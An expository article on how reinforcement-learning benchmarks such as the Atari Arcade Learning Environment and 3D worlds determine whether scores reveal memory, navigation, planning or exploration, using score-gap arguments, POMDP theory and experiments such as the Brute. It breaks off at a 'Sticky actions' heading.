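# How benchmark environments determine which agent abilities get measured: Atari games and first-person 3D worlds

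## Agents, environments and the Atari benchmark

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated world such as a video game, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers compare agents by their scores on the same set of environments, called a suite. The best-known suite is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into standard tests for learning and planning agents. From about 2016, researchers also built first-person 3D worlds, such as DeepMind Lab, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

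People often treat benchmark scores as evidence that an agent has broader abilities, such as memory, navigation, planning or exploration. A score is evidence of an ability only if the environment rewards that ability. If a player can win a game without remembering anything, an agent with no memory can score as well as one with an excellent memory. Whether a game requires memory depends on its design, including what appears on the screen, which actions the game accepts and when it awards points.

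### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the agent chooses an action, the environment changes in response and sends back an observation, and the agent uses that observation to update its internal state before choosing again. The observation is what the agent sees at that step. The agent also receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing.

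An episode is one complete run, for example a game of Pong from the first serve to the last point. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. Most learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In an example Murphy gives with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route has a slightly higher return. The discount factor also sets a rough horizon, which at 0.99 puts most of the weight on about the next hundred steps, or seven seconds of play for an agent that acts 15 times a second.

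A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

The state of an environment is everything about it that determines what can happen next. An observation may contain much less. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A picture of a door could match many places in the maze, and the right action may differ between them. An environment is partially observed when the current observation leaves out something the agent needs to act well.

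### Fully and partially observed decision processes

The standard mathematical model of the fully observed case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
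- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. When rewards are discounted and the task has no fixed end, some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier history.

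The partially observed version, the POMDP, adds two items, giving (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The environment still has the Markov property, but the agent cannot observe its state directly.

As Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, a single screen of Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, shows the positions of the paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity. Two screens can therefore be identical even though the ball is rising in one case and falling in the other. The paddle should move up in the first case and down in the second, but a policy that maps one screen to one action must treat both the same. A second screen resolves the ambiguity because the change in the ball's position gives its direction and speed.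 Giving the agent several screens instead of one thus changes Pong from a partially observed game to a nearly fully observed one.

When the missing information lies further back in time, the agent has to keep track of it. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can step east or west. A step moves it in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise, but a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares. It steps east and sees an ordinary square, so the probabilities that it is on the first, second and fourth squares are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It steps east again and sees another ordinary square, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the two observations were identical,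 the agent now has good reason to think that it has overshot the goal and should turn back west, which it could not have concluded from the current view alone.

Such a list of probabilities is called a belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to the current state, so it can replace the full history. The exact calculation is infeasible for anything as large as a video game, so practical agents instead use a window of recent observations or a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next.

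### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents ALE, software built on Stella, an open-source program that emulates the Atari console's hardware on an ordinary computer. An agent receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in a palette of 128 colours, and responds with one of 18 actions. Each action combines one of nine joystick positions, including the centre, with the button pressed or not pressed. The game runs at 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score, and an episode runs from a reset to the end of the game or a preset time limit.

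The console has only 128 bytes of working memory. Those bytes together with the joystick inputs are enough to work out what the emulator will do next, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, so the full state of an Atari game takes less space than this sentence. ALE can hand the agent those bytes instead of the screen. It can also save the state of the game and restore it later, which lets a planning program try out a line of play, see where it leads and go back. (The console has no source of randomness, which is why later versions of ALE offer "sticky actions", sometimes repeating the agent's previous action in place of the new one.)

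Bellemare and colleagues named three conditions for a suite of environments that could measure general competence. The environments should be varied enough to support a claim of generality. Each should be interesting enough to represent situations that an agent might meet in practice. An independent party should have created them, so that the experimenters' preferences do not influence the test. Commercial games fit the third condition well because their designers wanted to entertain people and did not know about the algorithms. Researchers created most of the tasks in research competitions, so those tasks reflected what researchers were already working on.

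Nobody picked the Atari games because they require memory or planning, so how much they require of either is an accident of game design and cheap hardware, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Environments can instead be built around one ability, but Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that this brings back the experimenter's bias, which independently designed games help avoid. Castro would rather extend a familiar suite than introduce an entirely new one for each capability. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice between Atari and purpose-built worlds depends largely on whether unplanned demands or experimenter bias is the bigger problem.

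Bellemare and colleagues split the suite into games for tuning and games for testing, to guard against methods that work only on the games used to develop them. They used five games for tuning (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders). To choose the test games, they took the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and no other disqualifying feature, and drew 50 at random. Ideally, a researcher would settle every detail of an agent on the five tuning games and then run it once on the 50 test games. Later work only partly followed this procedure. Machado and colleagues found that some researchers had chosen settings using the whole suite, and some had tuned them separately for each game.

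Raw scores mean little across games, because one game awards a single point where another awards hundreds. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, for which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula

100 × (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play).

Random play scores 0% and the reference human scores 100%. The reference human is one professional games tester, so 100% is one person's result under one set of playing conditions.

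### How DQN made Atari the common yardstick

ALE became famous mostly through DQN, the deep Q-network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN estimates Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible from then on, so an agent with correct Q-values need only pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning approaches the correct values by repeated adjustment. After each step, it moves the old estimate, Q(s, a), towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Atari games have far too many different screens for a table of Q-values, so DQN trains a convolutional neural network, the kind common in image recognition, to produce the estimates. The network takes in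 the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each available action.

Networks of this sort had often been unstable when combined with Q-learning. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores up to a million frames of recent experience and trains on random samples of them, because successive screens are too similar to be good training data. Their 2015 paper in *Nature*, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added a second, less frequently updated copy of the network to supply the targets. Google Research reports that switching off replay made performance much worse. During training, the program also treats every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. This allows one set of parameters to serve all games, but it prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small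 ones.

The 2013 version played seven games with the same architecture and learning settings. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human on three. The *Nature* version covered 49 games. Earlier programs had relied on hand-designed visual features, whereas DQN mapped raw pixels directly to joystick actions, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats that as the major achievement. DQN was also easy for other researchers to compare against, because the software was free, the games were fixed, and they could report every new method's results beside DQN's and a human's. Hundreds of papers followed within a few years. DQN's training length of 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed, also became the standard.

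Frame stacking, which means giving the agent its last few screens together, also became standard, and it matters a good deal for what Atari can measure. DQN sees every fourth frame and stacks four of those, so its input covers roughly a quarter of a second, which is enough to show motion. The choice of which frames to keep also affects what the agent can see. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink and were invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game.

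Hausknecht and Stone looked at the 49 games and could not identify any that remained partially observed with four screens of input. (Blackjack would have qualified because the dealer's cards are hidden, but ALE did not support it at the time.) However, Bellemare and colleagues found that exactly predicting the paddle in Atari Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions. Castro adds that changing the number of stacked or skipped frames has a large effect on scores, and concludes that researchers should treat ALE as a POMDP. These findings are compatible. Four screens do not determine the exact state, but a game tests memory only if the missing information would change the best action enough to affect the score. Hausknecht and Stone found no game where it plainly did, though this is weaker evidence than testing each game would provide.

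### Working definitions of the four abilities

Memory, navigation, planning and exploration are everyday words, and an experiment needs something it can check.

An agent uses memory when its choice depends on something it observed earlier in the episode and can no longer observe. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) measure this delay in steps in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*. If an event begins at step tₑ and lasts for a further Δt steps, and the agent needs the information at step tᵣ, the delay is ξ = tᵣ − tₑ − Δt + 1. For example, if a code appears only at step 10 and the agent must enter it at step 200, ξ is 191. They compare ξ with K, the number of steps that the agent can process at once. A delay within K requires short-term memory, and a longer one requires long-term memory. An agent that sees four stacked screens has a K of 4, so it needs some other store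 to remember the code. They define an environment as memory-intensive only if every piece of information that matters has a delay greater than 1. They say that Atari with frame stacking may give unrepresentative results.

The phrase "earlier in the episode" excludes knowledge carried over from previous episodes. If a key lies in the same room in every game, an agent can learn over thousands of episodes to go there. That knowledge is stored in the trained network, so the agent doesn't need to recall anything from the current episode. Cherepanov and colleagues classify this carry-over as procedural memory, as opposed to declarative memory. Designers can rule it out with procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds a new level for each episode.

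**Navigation.** An agent navigates when it reaches a place it cannot currently see, across a space that no single observation covers. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. Its wheels slip, its sensors sometimes misread a T-junction as an L-junction, and it may be fairly sure that it is in the north-east corner without knowing on which floor. It has to estimate its position from its past moves and observations, and sometimes its best option is to go and read a sign before heading for the goal. To test navigation, an experimenter can vary the starting point or the layout and record how often and how directly the agent reaches the goal. If neither varies, the agent can pass by repeating a memorised list of moves. A game that shows its whole playing field on one screen does not test navigation in this sense, because the agent only has to steer towards a target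 it can already see.

Researchers disagree about what counts as planning. On the older view, an agent plans if it runs a model of the world forward, considers possible futures and picks a sequence of actions on that basis. ALE's save-and-restore function allows this, but a full search one second ahead, with 18 actions at each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, object that this view ties planning to a mechanism. They see no good reason to deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly without any explicit search. They propose identifying planning by behaviour instead. A planning agent should cope with new arrangements of a problem, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

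The test case was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A recurrent network with no built-in model or search solved 99% of unseen levels after a billion steps of training, and it solved considerably more of the harder levels when it was made to wait a few steps before moving. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the check on an agent of the same design, with up to five of these thinking steps, and again found that it solved more levels. The benefit of extra thinking time suggests planning, but a recurrent network might also use the pause simply to finish processing the picture. The behavioural definition of planning is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores, because a score measures behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it.

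**Exploration.** An agent explores when it tries actions whose results it does not yet know, giving up some immediate reward to find better actions. The textbook example is a gambler who has to try several slot machines for a while before settling on the one that pays best. DQN explores in a crude way. It takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise, and lowers ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. This works when rewards are frequent. If reaching the first reward took ten exact choices in a row from 18 actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are easier than that, but Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, identified two, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are too sparse for this kind of exploration to work.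 They started training from points that human players had reached, and scores rose substantially, which suggests that much of the agent's difficulty was in reaching the rewards.

Exploration in this sense happens over the whole of training. The office robot that stops to read a sign is also gathering information, but it gathers and uses that information within a single episode, so it needs memory too. An environment can require one kind of information gathering without the other.

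### From scores to abilities

Machado and colleagues caution that score is not in itself an indicator of progress in AI. In some games, an agent can accumulate points by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the aim of the game. Even when an agent plays as intended, its score can reveal little about its memory, navigation, planning or exploration. In 2013, DQN won its best game of Pong 21 to 0. Its input of four screens showed the ball's direction, so it needed no memory beyond a quarter of a second. It could see the whole court, so it had nothing to navigate, and returning a ball takes very little planning. It also needed little exploration, because random play, which averaged −20.4 in the same experiments, won roughly one point every two games, and that was enough for learning to begin. Other Atari games require more than Pong does, and ALE contains dozens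 of them, so it remains to be asked what a high score across the suite shows about each ability.

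## Theory: when a score depends on an ability

The argument about memory in Pong applies to any environment and ability. It compares the best score any policy could achieve with the best score a policy could achieve without the ability.

### The score gap

Write J(π) for the expected score of a policy π, meaning its average over very many episodes. Let Π be the set of all policies, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that lack some ability, for example those that react only to the current screen. The score gap for that ability is

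(highest J(π) for any π in Π) − (highest J(π) for any π in Π₀).

Suppose the best policy in a game averages 100 points and the best policy without memory averages 60, a gap of 40. An agent that averages 80 must use memory, because no policy without it averages more than 60. If the best policy without memory also averaged 100, the gap would be zero, and no score in that game could show that an agent remembers anything.

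A low score cannot rule out an ability, even in a game where a high score can establish it. An agent that averages 50 in the first game may have no memory, but it may also remember well and see badly, or have had too little training.

An environment can be complicated and still have no gap. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe an extreme case in which actions and observations are related in many complex ways, but the reward is always at its maximum. Every policy is optimal there, including one that does nothing, so the gap is zero for every ability.

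Hidden information does not guarantee a gap either. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, removed the score and the clock from the screen in Atari Boxing. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it, averaged 86.9 points without them and 84.2 with them. The agent can throw the same punches whatever the clock shows. In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with access to the full history on 60% of the partially observed problems tested, although the paper notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

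### A corridor that requires memory

The simplest environment with a large memory gap is a corridor. The first screen shows a red or a green signal, each with probability ½. The agent can then only advance along the corridor, where every screen looks the same. On the last screen, it chooses left or right. Left earns +1 after red and −1 after green, and right earns the opposite. Let L be the total number of screens, counting the signal and the junction.

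An agent that remembers the colour always chooses correctly and expects a score of 1. Now consider an agent that sees only its last m screens. If L is greater than m, the signal has dropped out of view by the time the agent reaches the junction, so its input is identical in both cases. It must therefore go left with the same probability p after red as after green. After red it expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and after green it expects 1 − 2p. The average is

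½(2p − 1) + ½(1 − 2p) = 0

whatever p is. The gap is 1 when L exceeds m and zero otherwise. DQN's four stacked screens would be enough for a corridor of four screens and useless for one of five.

The expected score is an average, so one correct choice proves little. An agent that guesses is right half the time, but it gets ten in a row right only about once in a thousand tries. The signal also has to be unpredictable. If it were red in 95% of episodes, an agent that always went left would average 0.9, and the gap would shrink to 0.1.

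*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) lists an existing task of this design, TMaze Long, which has a corridor of 100 steps. The paper also introduces its own version, the Passive T-Maze, in which success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The best policy earns 1.0 on average, and the best memoryless policy earns 0.5.

Two recent theorems extend the argument well beyond corridors. Older theory, including Kaelbling and colleagues' work on belief states, showed that a certain kind of memory is sufficient for optimal play, but not whether a good agent needs it. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider two versions of a world that the agent cannot distinguish using only its current observation. If good play leads to the same situation in both versions but the right actions there differ, any agent that does well enough in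 both must have different memory contents in each. They also give a minimum for how different the contents must be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (never overlapping). With the corridor's payoffs and almost no discounting, an agent that averages 0.8 after each colour needs a difference of at least 0.8. If a single action is good enough in both versions, as with the clock in Boxing, the minimum is 0.

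*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for average performance over a set of tests, and shows how the loss from forgetting depends on how much the remembered information improves the odds. Suppose the colour indicates the correct side only 60% of the time. An agent that remembers the colour wins 60% of the time and one that forgets it wins 50%, a relative loss of one sixth, which is exactly Nayebi's lower bound for this case. If old information only slightly improves the odds in a game, the memory gap is therefore small, and a researcher would need many episodes to detect it.

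The derivation assumed that the agent can only move forward in the corridor. If it can also move sideways, it can follow the left wall after red and the right wall after green. Its position then records the colour, and each screen shows which wall is near. At the junction, the agent turns towards that wall. A policy that reacts only to the current screen therefore earns 1, and the gap disappears. The same strategy can work in Minecraft corridor tests if the agent can turn or step sideways along the way.

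An agent's own past actions can serve the same purpose. Repeat First is a card task that rewards the agent for naming the first card it saw. Although an episode can last 831 steps, Ni and colleagues point out that two steps of memory are enough, because an agent that answered correctly on the last step only has to copy that answer.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied how an environment can substitute for some of an agent's memory. Their agents had to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, and in some runs a path was visible on the ground. Simple linear agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal without a path, but they reached it reliably when the shortest path was visible. One size of agent also benefited from its own fading trail, although it was not explicitly rewarded for leaving or following one. This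 supports the posture argument only by analogy, because Martin and colleagues measured memory as the number of learned weights rather than as information carried within an episode.

A designer can close the loophole by preventing the agent from moving. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) shows the agent a visual cue and later holds the agent for 280 steps in "limbo", a tiny space where it can neither move nor change what it sees. When the agent then makes its choice, it can recall the cue only from internal memory.

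### When observation adds nothing

The score gap for perception is zero in any environment with deterministic rules, a fixed starting state and episodes of limited length, even in a video game, where perception seems indispensable. Machado and colleagues call an episodic environment with the first two properties "reproducible", and the original ALE was one.

Suppose a policy observes the game and chooses its actions without randomness, and in one run it takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T. A second player then starts the game again and plays this list without looking at the screen. The starting state and first action are the same, so the deterministic rules produce the same second state and the same reward. The second action is also the same, and so on to the end. The list therefore earns exactly the same score as the original policy.

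If the policy makes random choices, each run produces one of many possible lists of actions, and the policy's expected score is an average of the scores of those lists. At least one list scores as high as the average or higher. So for every policy that uses the screen, some open-loop policy does at least as well, and the best score is the same with or without observation.

This applies to games of any visual complexity and to navigation in a deterministic maze with a fixed start and goal. The Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences in Atari games, exploits this property directly. The proof assumes that the player can keep its place in the list, which takes a counter or some other simple form of memory. The proof also concerns only the best possible score. It doesn't cover finding the right list among the 18^T candidates, and looking at the screen can help a great deal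 with that search.

A single random event can create a gap between the best scores with and without perception. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Going down first guarantees 20 points. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two positions. In one, up earns 30 points and down earns nothing. In the other, down earns 30 and up earns nothing. A player who must fix both moves in advance expects 15 points from going up first, so the best fixed plan is to go down for 20. A player who can see where the first move led can go up first and always pick the winning second move, scoring 30, which is 10 more than the best fixed plan.

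Varying the starting conditions can have the same effect even if the rules stay deterministic. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists GameTraversalBenchmark, which tests planning on static 2D maps, as a benchmark with deterministic rules. A fixed list of moves is enough for any one of those maps, but no single list works across many maps, so a player has to look at the map. The score gap therefore depends on the whole set of episodes a researcher uses, and the same game can have no gap when tested on one level and a large gap when tested on a thousand levels.

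Some variation requires memory as well as perception. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a branching maze in which the goal is at the far left in one version and the far right in the other, and the agent does not know which version it is in. A deterministic memoryless policy keeps repeating the same path and has an expected return of about ½. The best policy tries one end and, if the goal is not there, goes to the other, which gives an expected return of about 1.

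### Exploration and planning

The definition needs to change for exploration. Suppose an agent receives its first reward only after n correct choices in a row, with k actions to choose from each time. Random play succeeds with probability (1/k)ⁿ, or once in kⁿ attempts on average. With four actions and ten choices, it succeeds once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. After a million attempts, the agent has about a 39% chance of never having received a reward.

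Yet the finished solution is a list of ten moves, and a policy that already contains the list needs no exploration, so the gap measured over finished policies is zero. Because exploration happens during training, we should compare learning algorithms instead. The gap is then the best score that any learning algorithm can reach within a fixed training budget, minus the best score that random exploration can reach within the same budget.

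On this definition, the hardest environments do not have the largest gaps. If every failed attempt looks the same, even an algorithm that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as random play. With a budget of a thousand attempts, both almost always fail, so the gap is close to zero. If the screen instead shows whether each choice was correct, a systematic learner can keep the correct moves and rule out one wrong option per attempt. There are three wrong options at each of ten points, so it succeeds by the 31st attempt, whereas random play still needs about a million. An environment rewards good exploration when the agent can see signs of progress before it earns points. Atari's hard-exploration games fall between the two cases.

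Planning raises a similar difficulty. *Universal Intelligence* describes a toy world with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at each step. Climbing earns nothing at first, but on the next step the agent slides down and earns 16 times what it would have earned by resting then. (All rewards halve with each step, to keep the total finite.) An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, and earns a little over five times as much in total as an agent that considers only the next reward and so always rests.

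The single rule "always climb" also earns the maximum without looking ahead, so there is no gap for planning here. In any fully observed environment, an agent can likewise earn the maximum without planning, because a large enough table can store the best move for each state. A gap for planning appears only when the agent faces situations for which it cannot have stored the answer, either because there are too many or because they are new. This is why unseen levels matter so much in the Sokoban experiments of Guez and colleagues.

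### What the best policy needs and what a learner uses

The score gap compares the best policies that exist, but a learning algorithm may find quite different ones. Researchers also usually cannot calculate the gap. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that computing the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Researchers instead train an ordinary agent and a restricted one and compare their scores.

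In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a suite around such a comparison. They call an environment "memory improvable" if agents given more information about the state score higher than agents given less, with other factors roughly equal. Their clearest example is the board game Battleship. One agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while a second sees a grid of all its previous hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide. An agent that gets only the first agent's information but has a working memory should be able to match the second agent's score. If the second agent could also see the hidden ships, the difference in scores would be larger, but memory alone could not close it.

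The measured gap is too large if the restricted agent trained badly, and too small if the unrestricted agent did. Tao and colleagues found that the number of game copies run in parallel and the width of the network both changed scores considerably. In several of their tests with simulated walking robots, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state scored higher than memoryless agents that saw all of it. This advantage can't have come from filling in missing information, because the memoryless agents already had that information. A higher score for a recurrent agent is therefore weak evidence that a task requires memory.

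Learners can also fail to settle on a good policy when one exists. *The act of remembering* (2020) describes a task in which every state looks the same and the agent has a small writable memory. With that memory, a simple policy solves the task perfectly, but Q-learning kept jumping between that policy and one that earned nothing.

An agent can score low for reasons other than poor memory. Ni and colleagues trained agents built on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and these solved the Passive T-Maze even when they had to remember the signal for 1,500 steps. They then moved the signal one step to the left of the start, so that the agent had to go and fetch it. The same kind of agent failed at 250 steps, although its memory was more than adequate and it could still reach the junction. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment, the problem of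 working out which earlier action led to a later reward. The step to the left led to a reward only at the end of the episode, and the agents did not learn to take it.

Total scores can also rise without any improvement in the ability being tested. In another of their tasks, Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples for small rewards, and then must choose the matching colour from three. Transformer agents earned much higher total rewards than agents with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, mostly because they collected more apples. On the longer versions, however, they chose the correct colour close to one time in three, about as often as they would by guessing. Judging by total reward alone would therefore have greatly overstated their advantage in long-term memory.

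An agent can sometimes learn to avoid the situations that require an ability. When Barsainyan and colleagues obscured the right-hand side of the Boxing ring, the agents learned to keep their opponents in the part they could see, so they did not need to remember where a hidden opponent was. A good score would not have shown that the agents could remember, even though the environment could have tested memory.

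### Every suite is a choice of weights

So far the argument has concerned one environment at a time, whereas claims about general ability usually rest on an average over a suite. Legg and Hutter took this idea as far as it can go. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and take the range to be every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that its total reward is limited to 1. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

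Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π expects in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score on this measure because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

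No one can compute K exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly and develops an approximate version. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) generalises the measure by allowing any non-negative weights in place of 2^(−K(μ)), which makes an ordinary benchmark average a special case. An average over 49 Atari games, for example, gives each game a weight of 1/49 and every other environment a weight of zero.

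Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the cultural biases of human intelligence tests, whose results depend on which problems the designers include and how they weight them. But their own measure still depends on a designer's choice, because it weights environments by program length, which varies with the programming language (formally, the reference computer). Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for reasonable choices. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that with a badly chosen reference computer, AIXI, the theoretical agent that is optimal under their original measure, scores close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Since scores depend on the designers' choices even when a measure covers all computable environments, they certainly do when a benchmark contains only a few dozen games.

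The weights determine how well a suite's average can measure an ability. If a separate network learns each game, the gap for the suite is the weighted average of the gaps for the games. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that 2 of 49 equally weighted games have a memory gap of 0.5 while the rest have none. The gap for the suite is 2 × 0.5 / 49, or about 0.02, so an agent with no memory can come within that distance of the best possible average. The two games may be excellent tests of memory, but they have little effect on the average, so a researcher interested in memory should look at their scores separately.

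Human-normalised scores add a less visible weighting because they have no upper limit. In a 49-game average, a single game at 4,900% contributes 100 percentage points, as much as human-level play in all 49 games would. The average can therefore depend mostly on abilities that matter in such a game, and very little on those that matter only in games with low scores.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising the idea, and defines a construct as a theoretical attribute that no one can observe directly. Personality is one example, and an agent's memory, as people usually talk about it, is another.

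*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence for a test's validity. A test has content validity if it covers the whole construct, not only a part that is easy to measure. The corridor covers a small part, since the agent has to remember only one bit of information, while real tasks may require it to store and update many facts. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard, such as how well the same agent finds its way back through a building. Convergent evidence would be agreement with other memory tests, and discriminant evidence would be a lack of agreement with tests of unrelated abilities. If agents ranked the same in the corridor as in Pong, the corridor might be measuring the general quality of their training.

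*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. In an extreme case, an agent repeats a fixed list of moves in a deterministic game and always gets the same score, which doesn't measure perception at all.

Recent work suggests that AI researchers often neglect these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, chosen from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability they tested or gave none, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A test can be valid even if its designers never checked, so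 *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. These figures describe language-model benchmarks, and the rates for game environments could be better or worse.

One way to check whether a score depends on an ability is to see how scores on different benchmarks correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 AI benchmarks, using the scores of existing models to look for convergent and discriminant evidence. These correlations depend on which models exist, so scores on two tests can correlate strongly just because the models with the most training do best on both. The score gap avoids this problem because it depends on the environment's rules and holds for every possible agent, including ones nobody has built.

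However, the gap shows only that an agent has enough of an ability to beat the best policy without it, in that environment and at that difficulty. Nayebi similarly argues that no theorem can show that an agent must track distinctions that its tests don't cover. Success in a corridor of 100 steps shows that an agent can remember one colour for 100 steps. Ni and colleagues trained LSTM agents that could solve shorter T-mazes, but at 250 steps the agents began to fail and did worse than guessing.

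## Experiments that change one feature of Atari

Nobody can calculate the score gap for a real Atari game, but researchers can change only one property of the game and see which agents lose points. So far they have mostly made the games less predictable, removed information from the screen, or edited the rules and graphics.

A lower score means different things depending on whether the agent trained with the change. If it trained on the altered game from the start, its score reflects what that game demands and how well the agent can learn it. If it trained on the original game and saw the change only during testing, its score is better evidence of how it had been playing the original. Such an agent can fail the test even when the altered game is easier.

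### Determinism and the Brute

In the original, deterministic ALE, some fixed list of actions scores as well as any policy that watches the screen. The Brute, an algorithm that Machado and colleagues describe in detail, looks for such a list as follows:

1. It plays a game and records the whole history: the first action, the screen and reward that followed, the second action, and so on to the end.
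2. It adds this history to a tree. The root of the tree is the start of the game, and each branch is an action. Two games that begin with the same 50 actions share a path for 50 steps and then split.
3. It works back from the last action to the first. The value of each action is the reward that followed it plus the value of the best known action at the next step. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the program never mistakes an unknown branch for a good one.
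4. In the next game, it starts at the root and takes the action with the highest value at each step, which replays the best game so far. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, and this starts a new branch. It does so less often at points it has already visited many times.

Suppose the best game so far earned 300 points, 200 of them from the 40th action onwards. In the next game, the Brute repeats the first 39 actions and takes a random 40th. This puts it on a branch with no stored values, so it plays randomly. If it earns 250 points from there, the new total is 350, and this becomes the game to replay. Because the rules are deterministic, trying an action once at a given point is enough to determine its immediate result.

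The Brute uses the screens only to identify its place in the tree. It cannot detect similarity between screens, so nothing it learns on one branch helps it on another.

Machado and colleagues gave the Brute and DQN 50 million frames on each of the five tuning games and averaged their scores over the last 100 episodes of training. The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A high score in the deterministic ALE was therefore poor evidence that an agent could interpret what it saw.

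The Brute did badly on some games even with deterministic rules. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points and DQN averaged 32.2. Some list of moves must match DQN's score, but the Brute did not find one.

### Sticky actions

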